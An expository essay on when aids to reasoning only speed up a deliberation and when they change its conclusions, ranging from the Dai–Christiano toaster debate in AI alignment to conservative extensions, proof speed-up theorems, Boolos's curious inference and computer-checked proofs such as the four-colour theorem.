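# Aids that only speed up a deliberation and aids that change its conclusions

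## When is an aid to thinking neutral?

When people work on a hard question, they usually write things down, look things up, run calculations on machines and ask other people. Some of these aids seem only to save time, since the person would have reached the same answer later without them, while others change the answer. The difference matters, for instance, to a doctor who wants a leaflet to inform patients without steering them. It also matters to philosophers and to researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend), because several of their theories define what a person values as whatever that person would conclude after long and careful thought.

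A *deliberation* is the process by which a person, group or machine settles on an answer to a question. An *aid* is anything outside the reasoner that the deliberation draws on, such as a calculator, a book, a form or an adviser. The *unaided endpoint* is the answer the reasoner would settle on with ample time and without the aid. It is often a range of answers, because the same person might settle differently on different days. A *pure speed-up* is an aid that only gets the reasoner to the unaided endpoint sooner.

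Let U be the spread of answers that the reasoner settles on with ample time and no aid, and A the spread reached with the aid. If a juror thinking alone would end at "guilty" in 70 of 100 imagined reruns and at "not guilty" in 30, then U is 70/30. The distance between U and A is the largest difference between their probabilities for any answer or group of answers, so an aid that leaves the juror at 72/28 has moved the spread by 0.02. For a pure speed-up, the distance is zero or close to it. Under the *same-endpoint test*, an aid is neutral if it yields only what the reasoner would eventually have reached unaided.

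Cailloux and Meinard (2018), in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, offer one way to specify how much time is ample and what the reasoner may come across in it. They model a person who has asked a decision analyst for help. The person's "deliberated judgment" is the set of propositions that the person would find well-grounded after taking all the relevant arguments into account. One argument trumps another when the person thinks it makes the other ineffective. That opinion can vary with mood or with whatever else the person has in mind, so the framework gives special weight to what holds in every such state, and an argument is decisive if nothing ever trumps it. "All the arguments" can be read pragmatically, as those available around the time of the decision, or idealistically, as every argument that anyone could possibly raise, including those that nobody has discovered yet. The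 choice of reading greatly affects U. An aid that supplies a sound but undiscovered argument changes nothing under the idealistic reading, because the argument was already in the set, but it may overturn the endpoint under the pragmatic one.

### A sum in a hundred steps

Suppose someone does a hundred-step sum by hand, with a 1% chance of slipping on each step. If the slips are independent and any slip spoils the total, the chance of a correct total is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. A calculator raises it to nearly 100%. Compared with a single pass by hand, the calculator is far from neutral, because about 63 times in 100 its total differs from the one the person would have reached.

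If the person instead has ample time, they can repeat the sum and accept a total once it has come up twice. Random slips usually produce different wrong totals, so the same wrong total rarely comes up twice, while the correct one recurs. The chance that the correct total has appeared at least twice is about 93% after ten attempts and above 99.8% after twenty. U therefore puts almost all its probability on the correct total, and the calculator reduces the time needed to reach it from an afternoon to a minute.

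This depends on the slips being random. Someone who always forgets to carry when a column adds up to exactly ten will get the same wrong total every time they repeat such a sum, so U stays at that total. The calculator then moves the endpoint to a total the person would never have reached alone. Yet hardly anyone would complain that it had overridden the person's judgment, because the person was trying to add, and the rules of addition give a different total.

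What a reasoner would do can therefore differ from what their method implies, and a tool can follow the method while contradicting the behavior. This distinction is much easier to draw in arithmetic, where everyone can state the method, than for a question like whether to take a job abroad, where no one can write down the procedure the person is supposedly following. Without a stated procedure, no one can tell whether a habit of thought is a slip in carrying it out or part of the procedure itself. In such cases, what the person would probably do, given time, is most of the evidence available, so we have to rely more on the same-endpoint test.

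### Computation, evidence and presentation

The calculator adds computation by working out what already follows from the numbers and the rules. Aids can also add evidence, which consists of facts that thinking alone could not have produced, and presentation, which is a different arrangement of what the reasoner already has. A street map adds all three. It supplies the positions of streets the traveler has never seen, shows nearby streets close together on the page, and saves the traveler from working out distances from a list of addresses.

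Presentation is the hardest of these to classify. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, compared computer models of problem-solving that worked from diagrams with models that worked from sentences containing the same information. A diagram groups information by its place on a plane, and it usually shows explicitly some things that the sentences only imply and a reader must work out, sometimes with great effort. The comparison rests on a definition Simon gave in 1978, which Davies (2001) summarizes. Two representations are informationally equivalent if everything in one can be inferred from the other, and computationally equivalent only if the inferences are also as easy to draw. *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024), an article on Simon's account, compares this to encoding the same data in a computer in several ways,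 each more or less suited to different kinds of processing.

The same conclusions may follow from a diagram and a page of sentences, but a reader infers only some of them, and the arrangement affects which. Sometimes a diagram only speeds up the reader, who would have drawn the same inference from the sentences with more effort. At other times, two readers given the same facts in different arrangements reach different answers. Extra time does not resolve the difference, because neither reader has any reason to look for what they missed.

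Aids that supply evidence are harder to classify. Whether a map changes a traveler's conclusion depends on what the traveler could have learned without it. If ample time includes time to walk the streets, the map only speeds up the deliberation, but if the traveler must stay in an armchair, the map changes the conclusion. Few travelers would object in either case. An aid can fail the same-endpoint test and still be a good aid, and it would be a mistake to refuse all new evidence just to preserve the conclusion one would have reached without it.

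### Unaided by what?

The person who did the hundred-step sum "by hand" had a pencil, written numerals and a technique learned from a teacher. Without these aids there may be no endpoint, since very few people could hold the whole sum in their heads, however long they had. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, start from this kind of dependence. They list long multiplication on paper, shuffling Scrabble tiles to prompt a word, the nautical slide rule, and language, books and diagrams in general. They claim that if part of the world does a job we would call thinking if it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the thinking.

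In the computer game Tetris, the button that turns a shape is close to a pure speed-up. Players fit falling shapes into gaps, and they press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit at all. They could also find out by imagining the shape turned. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio measured a 90-degree turn at about 300 milliseconds by button, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the mind. With unlimited time, players would get the same answer either way, so the button would be neutral. In a real game the shape keeps falling, so the button is not neutral, because the 700 milliseconds it saves can change where the shape lands.

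A person's unaided thinking may not be a neutral baseline. Clark and Chalmers describe the "Naked Mind" as a package of abilities that a person can bring to any task regardless of the surroundings, with everything else an optional extra. They grant that this package is of interest in its own right. But they think reliable access is what matters, and a calculator that someone always carries could offer that. They also point out that brains develop around language and the tools children use at school. If so, taking the tools away from an adult would not reveal an earlier, self-sufficient reasoner whose conclusions could serve as the standard.

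Their best-known case is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in his notebook, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. They count the entry as one of Otto's beliefs even before he looks, because he consults the notebook constantly, can get at it easily, automatically endorses what he finds there, and consciously endorsed each entry at some point in the past (they regard this last condition as arguable). Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, objects that human memory reconstructs and regulates what it holds, and that a notebook does neither.

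The dispute matters for U. Clark and Chalmers also describe a Twin Otto, who mistakenly wrote down the wrong street and so walks to 51st Street when the museum is on 53rd. If the notebook is part of the reasoner, Twin Otto's unaided endpoint is 51st Street, and a friend who corrects him has changed it. If the notebook is an aid, it led him to the wrong street. Automatic endorsement makes the problem worse, because it is one reason to count the notebook as part of Otto and also the reason he wouldn't notice an altered entry.

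We can test whether a tool is neutral by stating a starting kit, such as pencil, paper, ordinary language and conversation with friends, and comparing the spread a person reaches with that kit to the spread they reach when the tool is added. This doesn't require deciding where the mind stops, but it makes neutrality relative to the kit. If people adopt ten tools one after another, and each moves the spread by at most 0.02 from where the last one left it, the total movement can reach 0.2, even though each tool looked neutral against a baseline that included the earlier ones.

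### Dai and Christiano on the toaster

In July 2017 the researcher Jessica Taylor published *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, a critique of Paul Christiano's plan for building AI systems that stay aligned with their users. Taylor argued, among other things, that parts of the plan were hard to analyze formally because they required a model of humans as reasoners with limited computing power. In the comments, Christiano and Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the plan, argued about what would justify confidence in any process of deliberation. Their exchange is probably the most direct discussion of neutral aids in the alignment literature.

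Dai could see two grounds for such confidence. One is a "white-box" understanding, which consists of a formal definition of ideal reasoning, an account of why the definition is right, and an argument that a particular algorithm comes close to it. The other is a "black-box" understanding, which defines ideal reasoning by the spread of outcomes a group of people would produce if they were given a question in an ideally safe and supportive environment. A process is acceptable if its own spread is similar enough. In the notation above, Dai wants either a proof that the reasoning stays correct or evidence that A is close to U.

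Dai was not hopeful about the black-box route. Nobody can collect data on where ideal reasoning would lead on philosophical questions, and even a black box that matched it well on the questions people had checked might not match it on an unusual one. Dai had already warned in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013) that a design its makers do not understand is hard to test or debug.

Christiano answered that an AI system needs to be competent and to leave humans in control while they reflect however they like, but it does not need to reproduce what they would value on reflection. So he hoped to show only that a deliberation could become smarter without introducing "bad" optimization, which he tentatively defined as the kind that resists correction. Dai replied that a process with an opaque component could be justified only by its spread of outcomes, and Christiano responded with the example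 of a toaster.

In Christiano's example, an ordinary engineer, less capable than him in every respect, designs and builds a toaster while he watches for tricks. Christiano checks that it toasts, but he has no philosophical or mathematical understanding of how the engineer came up with the design. He asked whether he must now show that owning the toaster leaves the outcomes of his thinking unchanged. He said it probably changes them, since it affects what he eats and so, slightly, the balance among his drives, but he would use it anyway. He asked the same question about a SAT solver (a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true) and a textbook on relativity.

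Dai first argued that an AI that reasons correctly should not let food influence its conclusions at all, and would admit a new component only after weighing arguments and evidence that the component was safe. Christiano then asked about himself, an ordinary human who trusts his future self even though that future self will use toasters. Dai replied that people have a good deal of black-box evidence about toasters. A toaster might change a particular outcome, but human deliberation is so noisy that the overall spread of outcomes would hardly change. Dai made a similar argument about the textbook, adding that a reader could eventually work out its contents alone.

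This reply is stronger than it may appear. On this reply, Christiano's observation is correct but doesn't count against the test, because a tool can change what someone decides on a given occasion without changing the odds of each decision. Dai's standard, which compares A with U, also catches faults that Christiano's search for bad optimization misses. For example, a misprinted table of logarithms has no aims and wasn't designed to mislead, but it causes errors in every calculation that relies on it.

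Good evidence that a tool is neutral is hard to get, because random variation between deliberations can hide a shift in their conclusions without cancelling it. Suppose a person is equally likely to reach either of two conclusions, and a tool changes the odds to 51/49. Detecting that shift by ordinary statistical standards (a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of catching a real shift) would take about 39,000 deliberations with the tool and as many without. No one has run anything like that for toasters. People are confident that toasters are neutral because they know roughly what toasters do and can't think of how browning bread would cause a systematic error about ethics. That is a judgment about how the tool works, which is closer to Christiano's approach than to a measured comparison of outcomes.

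Christiano's view is strongest in explaining why some shifts are tolerable. Almost everything that happens to a person during a long deliberation changes its result a little, and he pointed out that new memories do so by default. A standard that treated every such change as damage would condemn ordinary life and learning. A manipulative adviser differs from a toaster because the direction of the adviser's influence is chosen. The adviser picks words for their effect on the conclusion, whereas the toaster's influence is unrelated to the question. Even if both moved U by 0.02, it would be reasonable to keep the toaster and dismiss the adviser, who can be expected to push again, and harder when more is at stake. Christiano's standard also doesn't require U, since one can watch the engineer at work without knowing where one's own thinking will end.

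It lacks an account of "bad". Christiano agreed that the property is hard to formalize, but he thought it was easier to establish than correctness. He also thought it was possibly part of correctness, since good reasoners may need something like an immune system for their thinking. He suggested that Dai's arguments would cover the examples only if "bad" could mean manipulating or biasing the outputs, which brings their positions closer than either acknowledged. But a bias is a departure from some baseline, and if that baseline is the conclusion the reasoner would otherwise have reached, defining "bad" this way brings back U.

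The remaining disagreement is about errors that look harmless. Dai observed that a textbook might contain subtle mistakes that lead its reader wrong on a few questions, and that this is tolerable today because nobody can exploit them. With much more capable AI systems, someone could search for exactly those questions and exploit the mistakes, even though nobody made them on purpose. Dai seems to be right about this, so Christiano's standard has to cover everyone who might learn where the tool fails, not just the tool and its maker. Dai's standard needs tightening too, because an adviser who is honest on 999 questions and corrupt on one will look excellent on average. The comparison of A with U has to hold for each question, and most strictly for those where somebody has something to gain.

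Whether an aid is neutral matters more for *idealized reflection* than for a decision such as buying a toaster, where the buyer can notice a mistake and recover. Idealized reflection is any hypothetical, improved process of thinking whose output is used to define what someone values or should conclude. The best-known proposals imagine people who know more and think faster, or a person with an unlimited computer. Nobody will run these processes in full and inspect the result, and if the output defines the person's values, there is no independent standard for calling it mistaken. A definition that allowed no aids would rule out even pencils and language, while one that allowed every aid would let the most persuasive one determine the outcome. Anyone who writes such a definition therefore has to say which aids the thinker may use. They cannot leave that choice to the thinker's verdict at the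 end, because the aids will have helped to form it.

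## Stronger mathematics as a shortcut to the same theorems

The rules of reasoning in formal mathematics are fully explicit, so we can define exactly what it means for an aid to only speed a reasoner up. A *theory* is a set of axioms in a fixed language, and it proves whatever follows from those axioms by the rules of logic. A theory T2 is a *conservative extension* of a theory T1 if T2 proves everything that T1 proves and proves nothing new in T1's language. T2 may prove many new theorems, but all of them use vocabulary that T1 lacks.

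A theory of whole numbers whose only vocabulary is 0, 1, addition and equality can express "x is even" as "there is a y such that x = y + y". We can add a symbol E, with an axiom that E(x) holds exactly when there is such a y. If x = y + y and z = w + w, then x + z = (y + w) + (y + w), so E(x) and E(z) imply E(x + z). Applying this three times shows that the sum of any four even numbers is even.

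Replacing every E(x) with the phrase it abbreviates turns a proof that uses E into one that doesn't. The lines get longer, but every step remains valid, and the axiom for E becomes the trivial statement that there is such a y exactly when there is such a y. A conclusion that never contained E stays the same, so the old theory already proved it. One symbol saves only a little writing, but the savings compound. If a mathematician adds twenty more symbols, each defined by using the one before it twice, writing out the last one takes 2^20 copies of E, more than a million.

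### Hilbert's hope

In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert hoped to show that most of mathematics was an aid of this kind. He trusted "finitary" reasoning, which covers calculations such as 7 + 5 = 12 and general laws such as x + y = y + x, where anyone can check each instance by calculating. The rest, including everything about infinite sets, was "ideal" mathematics. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* (Zach, 2005) describes the two-part plan he proposed in 1921. Mathematicians would first formalize classical mathematics in systems of axioms, and then use only finitary reasoning to prove that those systems are consistent, meaning that they never prove both a statement and its negation.

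If ideal mathematics is consistent, every general finitary law it proves is correct. Suppose it proved such a law that failed for the number 1,000. A finite calculation would show the failure, and since ideal mathematics includes such calculations, it would prove both the law and a counterexample, and so be inconsistent. If the consistency proof were itself finitary, a finitary reasoner could use this argument to prove each law that ideal mathematics proves. Ideal mathematics would then be conservative over finitary reasoning.

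Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems (1931) defeat the plan. They apply to any consistent theory that has a mechanical test for its axioms and enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Gödel coded proofs as numbers, which turns "this theory is consistent" into the law that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. By the second theorem, the theory cannot prove this law about itself. If finitary reasoning fits into a formal theory F, and F is part of ideal mathematics, then F cannot prove ideal mathematics consistent, because even ideal mathematics cannot prove its own consistency. But ideal mathematics does prove that F is consistent. This is a finitary law that F cannot prove, so ideal mathematics is not conservative over F.

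The argument works only if finitary reasoning fits into a formal theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Did the Incompleteness Theorems Refute Hilbert's Program?*, Gödel later said that Alan Turing's 1937 analysis of formal systems showed his incompleteness theorems were general enough to refute Hilbert. Logicians now usually identify finitary reasoning with primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory of functions that can be calculated by simple step-by-step rules. Part of Hilbert's hope survives for this theory. Patrick Caldon and Aleks Ignjatović, whose abstract Zach reproduces in *Caldon and Ignjatović on Mathematical Instrumentalism*, studied a stronger theory that allows proof by induction for a limited class of statements. The stronger theory is conservative over primitive recursive arithmetic, and some of its proofs are more than exponentially shorter.

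A mathematician who moves from F to ideal mathematics can thus prove more theorems, as well as prove them faster, since no amount of reasoning in F would prove that F is consistent. By the same-endpoint test, ideal mathematics is therefore not a neutral aid, but it is hard to see this as interference. Some philosophers hold that anyone who accepts a theory's axioms is already committed to its consistency, whether or not the axioms prove it. On that view, the mathematician already had reason to believe the new theorem but could not derive it in F.

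### Field's physics without numbers

Hartry Field's *Science Without Numbers* (1980) revived the idea of mathematics as a conservative instrument, but applied it to physics instead of finitary arithmetic. As a nominalist, Field denies that numbers, sets and functions exist, so he had to explain why physicists find them so useful. He argued that mathematics only shortens inferences between statements about the physical world. In his definition, which Wright (1992) quotes in *Nominalism and the Contingency of Abstract Objects*, a mathematical theory S is conservative if, for any body N of statements that mention no mathematical objects, every such statement that follows from N and S together also follows from N alone.

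This can explain physics only if physics can be stated without numbers. Field rewrote Newton's theory of gravity in terms of points and regions of space-time. Instead of giving a distance in meters, for example, one can say that two points are as far apart as two others. A physicist can then assign coordinates, calculate, and translate the result back into a statement about points. If mathematics is conservative, that statement already followed from Field's version of the theory without the coordinates.

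Stewart Shapiro objected in "Conservativeness and Incompleteness" (1983) that Gödel's theorems apply here too. Ketland explains how in *conservative extensions of nominalistic theories* (2000), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. In Field's N, configurations of points can stand in for whole numbers, so some statement about points and regions expresses, in code, that N is consistent. The ordinary mathematical theory of space-time proves that statement, but N does not.

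Whether this refutes Field depends on what "consequence" means. A statement is a *deductive* consequence of some premises if one can derive it from them in finitely many steps, and a *semantic* consequence if there is no possible case in which the premises are true and it is false. The two coincide in first-order logic, which generalizes only over individual objects, by Gödel's completeness theorem. They differ in second-order logic, which also generalizes over sets or properties of objects. If N is a second-order theory, its consistency statement is a semantic consequence of N but not a deductive one. In that case, mathematics lets us derive more from N without adding to N's semantic consequences.

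If N is second-order, Field's answer to Shapiro was that he had never meant consequence as a matter of derivations. Wright describes Field's notion as a basic one of possibility, on which a conclusion follows if it could not be false while the premises are all true. If N is first-order, Field's answer concerns the axioms about regions, which say that for any condition that at least one point meets, there is a region made up of exactly the points that meet it. Shapiro's argument works only if these conditions may mention sets once set theory is added. Field kept set-theoretic vocabulary out of them, and the extension is then conservative in both senses.

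Ketland accepted the technical point but thought it begged the question, because people who believe in sets do so partly because sets let them define additional regions. Field also granted that the original physics proves some statements about space-time that N does not, and replied in part that those statements are irrelevant to physics. Ketland answered that nobody knows this.

Field's position is a good defense of nominalism, since a nominalist mainly needs to show that mathematics never leads from true premises about the world to a false conclusion. It is a weaker account of mathematics as a time-saver. If no one can derive a consequence, more time won't help anyone reach it, and only an imagined reasoner who knows every consequence from the start would have it. Only deductive conservativeness guarantees that whatever can be proved with the mathematics can also be proved, more slowly,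 without it.

### How much a stronger theory saves

In 1936 Gödel announced that each step up in the order of arithmetic, from numbers to sets of numbers, then to sets of those sets, and so on, shortens some proofs beyond any computable bound. His claim, as stated in *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005), is that for any computable function g, there are infinitely many formulas whose shortest proof in the lower system is longer than g(l), where l is the length of the formula's shortest proof in the next system up. Gödel gave no proof, but Rohit Parikh, Jan Krajíček and Samuel Buss later supplied proofs.

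Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, found that adding axioms can produce the same effect without moving to a higher-order system. As Daoud and Pakhomov (2025) note in *Speedup for Presburger Arithmetic*, their result implies that any new axiom is enough, provided that the original theory T has a mechanical test for its axioms, contains a little arithmetic and does not already prove the new axiom.

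Call the new axiom α, and suppose there were a computable function g such that every theorem of T with an n-symbol proof using α also has a proof of at most g(n) symbols without it. For any statement ψ, "α or ψ" has a very short proof using α. So if T alone proves "α or ψ", it has a proof within a length that a computer can calculate in advance, and the computer could look for one by checking every string of symbols up to that length. This would settle whether T together with the denial of α proves ψ, because it does so exactly when T alone proves "α or ψ". But T with the denial of α is a consistent theory containing some arithmetic, and no computer can settle for every ψ whether such a theory proves it. So there is no such bound.

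With a conservative extension, by contrast, there is always a computable bound on the length of proof the old theory needs. To compute it for a given n, one lists every proof of at most n symbols in the stronger theory, keeps those whose last line is in the old language, and searches for an old proof of each last line. Every search succeeds because the extension is conservative, and the length of the longest proof found is the bound. For theories with enough arithmetic, an extension is therefore conservative exactly when there is a computable bound on how much it shortens proofs.

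The savings in proof length can be enormous. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, has a conservative extension called ACA0, which adds sets of numbers. Pakhomov and Daoud (2026), in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, describe the savings using a function that starts at 1 and at each step raises 2 to the power of the last value: 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and then a number with 19,729 digits. Solovay (2002), in *ACA, Conservativeness, Speed-up, etc*, discusses a series of theorems, each stating that some part of Peano arithmetic is consistent. The nth theorem has a proof in ACA0 whose length grows with the square of n, but the length of any proof in Peano arithmetic is at least the value this function reaches after n steps.

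Pakhomov and Daoud's own result on Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, shows how shorter proofs can arise when two theories have the same language and exactly the same theorems. For each n, they constructed a short sentence stating that every number can be divided, with a remainder, by every positive number up to 2^(2^n). With induction, the proof is short. Dividing zero leaves remainder zero, and going from x to x + 1 either raises the remainder by one or resets it to zero and raises the quotient by one.

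The other set of axioms has no induction, but for each prime p it has an axiom that lists the p possible remainders on division by p. Pakhomov and Daoud showed that any proof of the sentence from these axioms must use the axiom for some prime above 2^(2^n − 1), and that axiom is longer than 2^(2^n − 1) symbols. When n is 10, this is more than 10^307 symbols. Induction covers all the divisors with a single argument, whereas these axioms treat the primes one by one.

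### Boolos's curious inference

In "A Curious Inference" (1987) the logician George Boolos gave an example that needs no coding of proofs. It has five premises, which Ketland (2025) sets out in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*. Read s(x) as "the number after x":

- f(n, 1) = s(1)
- f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x)))
- f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x))
- D(1)
- if D(x), then D(s(x))

The conclusion is that D holds of f(5, 5), where 5 abbreviates s(s(s(s(1)))). The obvious proof goes from D(1) to D(2), then to D(3), and so on up to f(5, 5). But f grows extremely fast. Under the premises, f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2^x, and f(3, x) is an exponential stack of x 2s. f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 2s, and f(5, 5) is far larger. Boolos proved that any derivation of this conclusion in a standard textbook system of first-order logic has at least f(4, 4) symbols.

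In second-order logic, the proof takes about a page. Call a set *inductive* if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains s(x). Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. N is inductive. By the last two premises, the set of things that satisfy D is also inductive, so D holds of everything in N. The rest of the proof shows that applying f to members of N always gives a member of N.

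The first value of f(1, x) is s(1), which is in N, and each later value is two steps on from the one before, so all of them are in N. Suppose that f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. The first value of f(s(n), x) is again s(1). Each later value is f(n, y), where y is the previous value. Since y is in N, f(n, y) is too. So f(s(n), x) is also in N for every x in N, and it follows that f(n, x) is in N for all n and x in N. Since 5 is in N, f(5, 5) is in N, so D holds of it.

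The definition of N quantifies over sets, which is not possible in first-order logic. Still, the premises and conclusion are first-order and the inference is valid, so by the completeness theorem the conclusion can in principle be proved in first-order logic too.

Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave the problem to automated theorem provers, programs that search for a proof without human guidance. The provers they used work in higher-order logic, which includes second-order logic, but none could solve the problem without help. The researchers then supplied two definitions, one of "inductive" and one saying that f(x, y) belongs to N. With a time limit of 300 seconds, the prover E found a proof in 13.8 seconds, Zipperposition in 85.7 and Leo-III in 231. When the researchers merged the two definitions into one, E took about 0.3 seconds. The provers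 found the intermediate lemmas themselves, which surprised the researchers.

The provers had failed to introduce the definitions themselves because their designers built them to work without the *cut* rule, which lets a proof establish a lemma and then use it. Without cut, a prover need not consider every statement that might be a helpful lemma. This keeps the search manageable but also removes some short proofs from it. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) still describes provers of this type as generally unable to introduce such definitions. Adding one line of notation, which does not change what is provable in principle, produced an answer in under a second where there had been none.

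### Would the reasoner "eventually" get there?

A computer with unlimited time and memory could go through all first-order proofs in order of length and reach Boolos's conclusion after finitely many steps. No physical reasoner could do this, because the shortest proof in Boolos's system has at least as many symbols as the value of an exponential stack of 65,536 2s. A stack of five 2s already gives a number with 19,729 digits, whereas the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

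If "eventually" allows unlimited resources, the second-order proof is a pure speed-up, as is every other conservative shortcut. If it means within any amount of time a physical reasoner could have, the unaided endpoint U is "no answer" and the aided endpoint A is "yes", so the distance between them is 1, the largest possible. Even then, it would be odd to say that the proof had biased anyone, because it filled a gap rather than replacing one answer with another. A conservative extension of a consistent theory can only fill gaps, since it can never prove the opposite of something the theory proves. The same-endpoint test should therefore distinguish aids that supply a missing answer from aids that overturn an existing one.

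An aid that fills only some gaps can still mislead. Suppose an engineer has a shortcut for proving that a design is cheap but none for proving that it is unsafe. Everything the engineer proves will be true, and could have been proved without the shortcut given unlimited time. But the engineer will approve more unsafe designs than someone with both shortcuts or neither. Conservativeness guarantees that each theorem can be proved without the aid, but not that a person will have a balanced set of theorems when making a decision.

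We also need to decide which notions an unaided reasoner starts with. Boolos observed that people readily see that the inference is valid, and concluded that no standard first-order system is a good idealization of how people recognize logical consequences. Ketland gives everyday examples, such as the fact that if 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two share a house. People with no mathematical training find this obvious, yet Ketland estimates that a first-order derivation that avoids numbers and sets would probably need more than 100 million symbols. People seem to bring notions like "and so on" and "more of these than of those" to such questions from the start. The unaided baseline should include these notions along with pencil and paper, because no real person has ever lacked them.

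Ketland uses the same examples against Field. A nominalist who knows that the inference about the houses is valid apparently learned this from mathematics, and the proof without mathematics is too long to carry out. If mathematics is conservative, the long proof exists, but the nominalist still needs a reason that does not rest on mathematics to believe that mathematics is conservative.

### When the order of steps matters

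Theorems accumulate, and proving one does not prevent a mathematician from proving another, so the order of work makes no difference to what is provable. In many other procedures, such as simplifying an expression, each step replaces what was there before. A student simplifying (11 + 9) × (2 + 4) can start on the left and get 20 × (2 + 4), or start on the right and get (11 + 9) × 6. Both routes then lead to 20 × 6, which is 120.

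A set of rules for replacing expressions is *confluent* if any two expressions reached from the same starting expression can be turned into a common one by further steps. It is *terminating* if no series of steps goes on forever. When both hold, every starting expression has exactly one final result, whatever the order of the steps. A shortcut that jumps to any expression the rules could have reached therefore doesn't change the final result.

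Checking confluence directly would mean comparing series of steps of every length. *Newman's lemma*, which Max Newman proved in 1942, makes it enough to check single steps. If the rules terminate, and any two expressions reached in one step from the same expression lead to a common expression, then the rules are confluent. To see why, suppose that one route from an expression begins with a step to p and ends at x, and another begins with a step to q and ends at y. By assumption, p and q lead to a common expression r. Because the rules terminate, we can use induction and assume that any two expressions reached from p, or from q, lead to a common expression. Since p leads to both x and r, these two lead to a common expression t. Since q leads to both t (through r) and y, these two also lead to a common expression, which x reaches through t.

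The lemma fails without termination. Suppose the rules allow b to become a or c, and c to become b or d. Two reasoners who diverge at a single step can still reach the same result. If one goes from b to a and the other from b to c, the second can return to b and then go to a. Likewise, if they diverge at c, both can reach d. But no rule changes a or d, and a reasoner who starts at b may move back and forth between b and c before stopping at either a or d. Two reasoners who each take several steps can therefore finish with different results.

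The simplest failure of confluence has two rules, a → b and a → c, and no rule that applies at b or c, so the first step decides the result. If an unaided reasoner takes each rule half the time, U is 50/50 between b and c. An aid that always goes from a to b changes this to 100/0, a distance of 0.5. The aid breaks no rule, so someone checking its steps one at a time would find no error. Adding a third rule, b → c, would restore confluence, but only by settling the result in favor of c.

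## Computer-checked proofs, from four colours to the Riemann hypothesis

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-color theorem with a computer that checked far more cases than a person could. The theorem states that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same color. Appel and Haken trace the question to 1852, when Francis Guthrie, who had just finished university in London, asked it in a letter to his brother.

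The proof starts from the assumption that some maps need five colors, and uses one with as few countries as possible. If a country on this map had only three neighbors, one could shrink it to a point, color the smaller map with four colors, and put the country back in a color its neighbors don't use. So the map can't contain such a country. Related arguments rule out countries with two or four neighbors, but every map has some country with at most five, and mathematicians couldn't rule out five in the same way. Robin Wilson's history of the problem describes little further progress on such arguments until 1913.

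Appel and Haken replaced the country with five neighbors by a list of nearly 2,000 larger groups of countries. They showed that a smallest map needing five colors would have to contain at least one group on the list, and used a computer to show that it could contain none of them. To rule out a group, the program went through the ways of coloring the ring of countries around it. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colorings, even ignoring which color is which. The work took more than 1,000 hours of computer time.

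### Tymoczko and Burge on trusting the computer

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979) that anyone who accepts the four-color theorem as a theorem has changed the meaning of "proof". On the traditional view, a mathematician can go through every step of a proof, and so knows the theorem *a priori*, by reasoning alone. The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote his conclusion that the use of computers "introduces empirical experiments into mathematics". He thought we can know the four-color theorem only *a posteriori*, from experience, because the computer or its program might be faulty.

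This argument covers too much. Someone who does a hundred-step sum on paper relies on the pencil marks not changing and on remembering which column comes next. If that kind of reliance makes knowledge empirical, most long proofs by hand are empirical too. The dispute went on for decades, and *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) still called the problem controversial. Swart (1980) thought it reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them, and proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem. But Tymoczko's claim was about how people know the theorem, and people can learn even an a priori truth from empirical evidence, such as a newspaper report.

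Tyler Burge's reply, "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), concerns how people know a theorem. A mathematician on page 40 of a proof relies on remembering what page 3 established. Burge had argued earlier that memory, when it works properly, preserves both the result and its original warrant (whatever made it reasonable to believe), so "my memory is reliable" is not an extra premise of the proof. He treated accepting another person's word in a similar way and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* notes, extended the account to computer-aided proofs.

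Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* explains the distinction on which the account depends. People have a *justification* when they can cite good reasons for a belief, but they can have an *entitlement* to a belief without being able to cite any. So on Burge's view, a user may be entitled to accept a program's result without first compiling statistics on how often the machine fails. The entitlement lapses if there is some sign of a fault. A priori warrant doesn't require certainty, which people also lack about long proofs done by hand.

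In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey agree with Burge about Appel and Haken, whose program automated steps that people already took. They think a language model is different because its users can't tell whether it reasons in any comparable way, so they propose attaching a program that checks the model's proofs as a person would.

I would side with Burge here, but the reply does not settle whether the computer is a neutral aid, because a program can preserve the warrant of a proof that nobody would have found without it.

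### What a proof checker checks

A proof checker takes a complete formal proof and accepts or rejects it. In Lean, the checker used for most of the 2026 results, a statement is a *type* and a proof of it is an object of that type. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P and Q, then Q and P" is a function that takes such a pair and swaps its parts. A small core program called the *kernel* works out the type of each proof and checks that it matches the statement. The kernel would reject a function that returned the pair in its original order.

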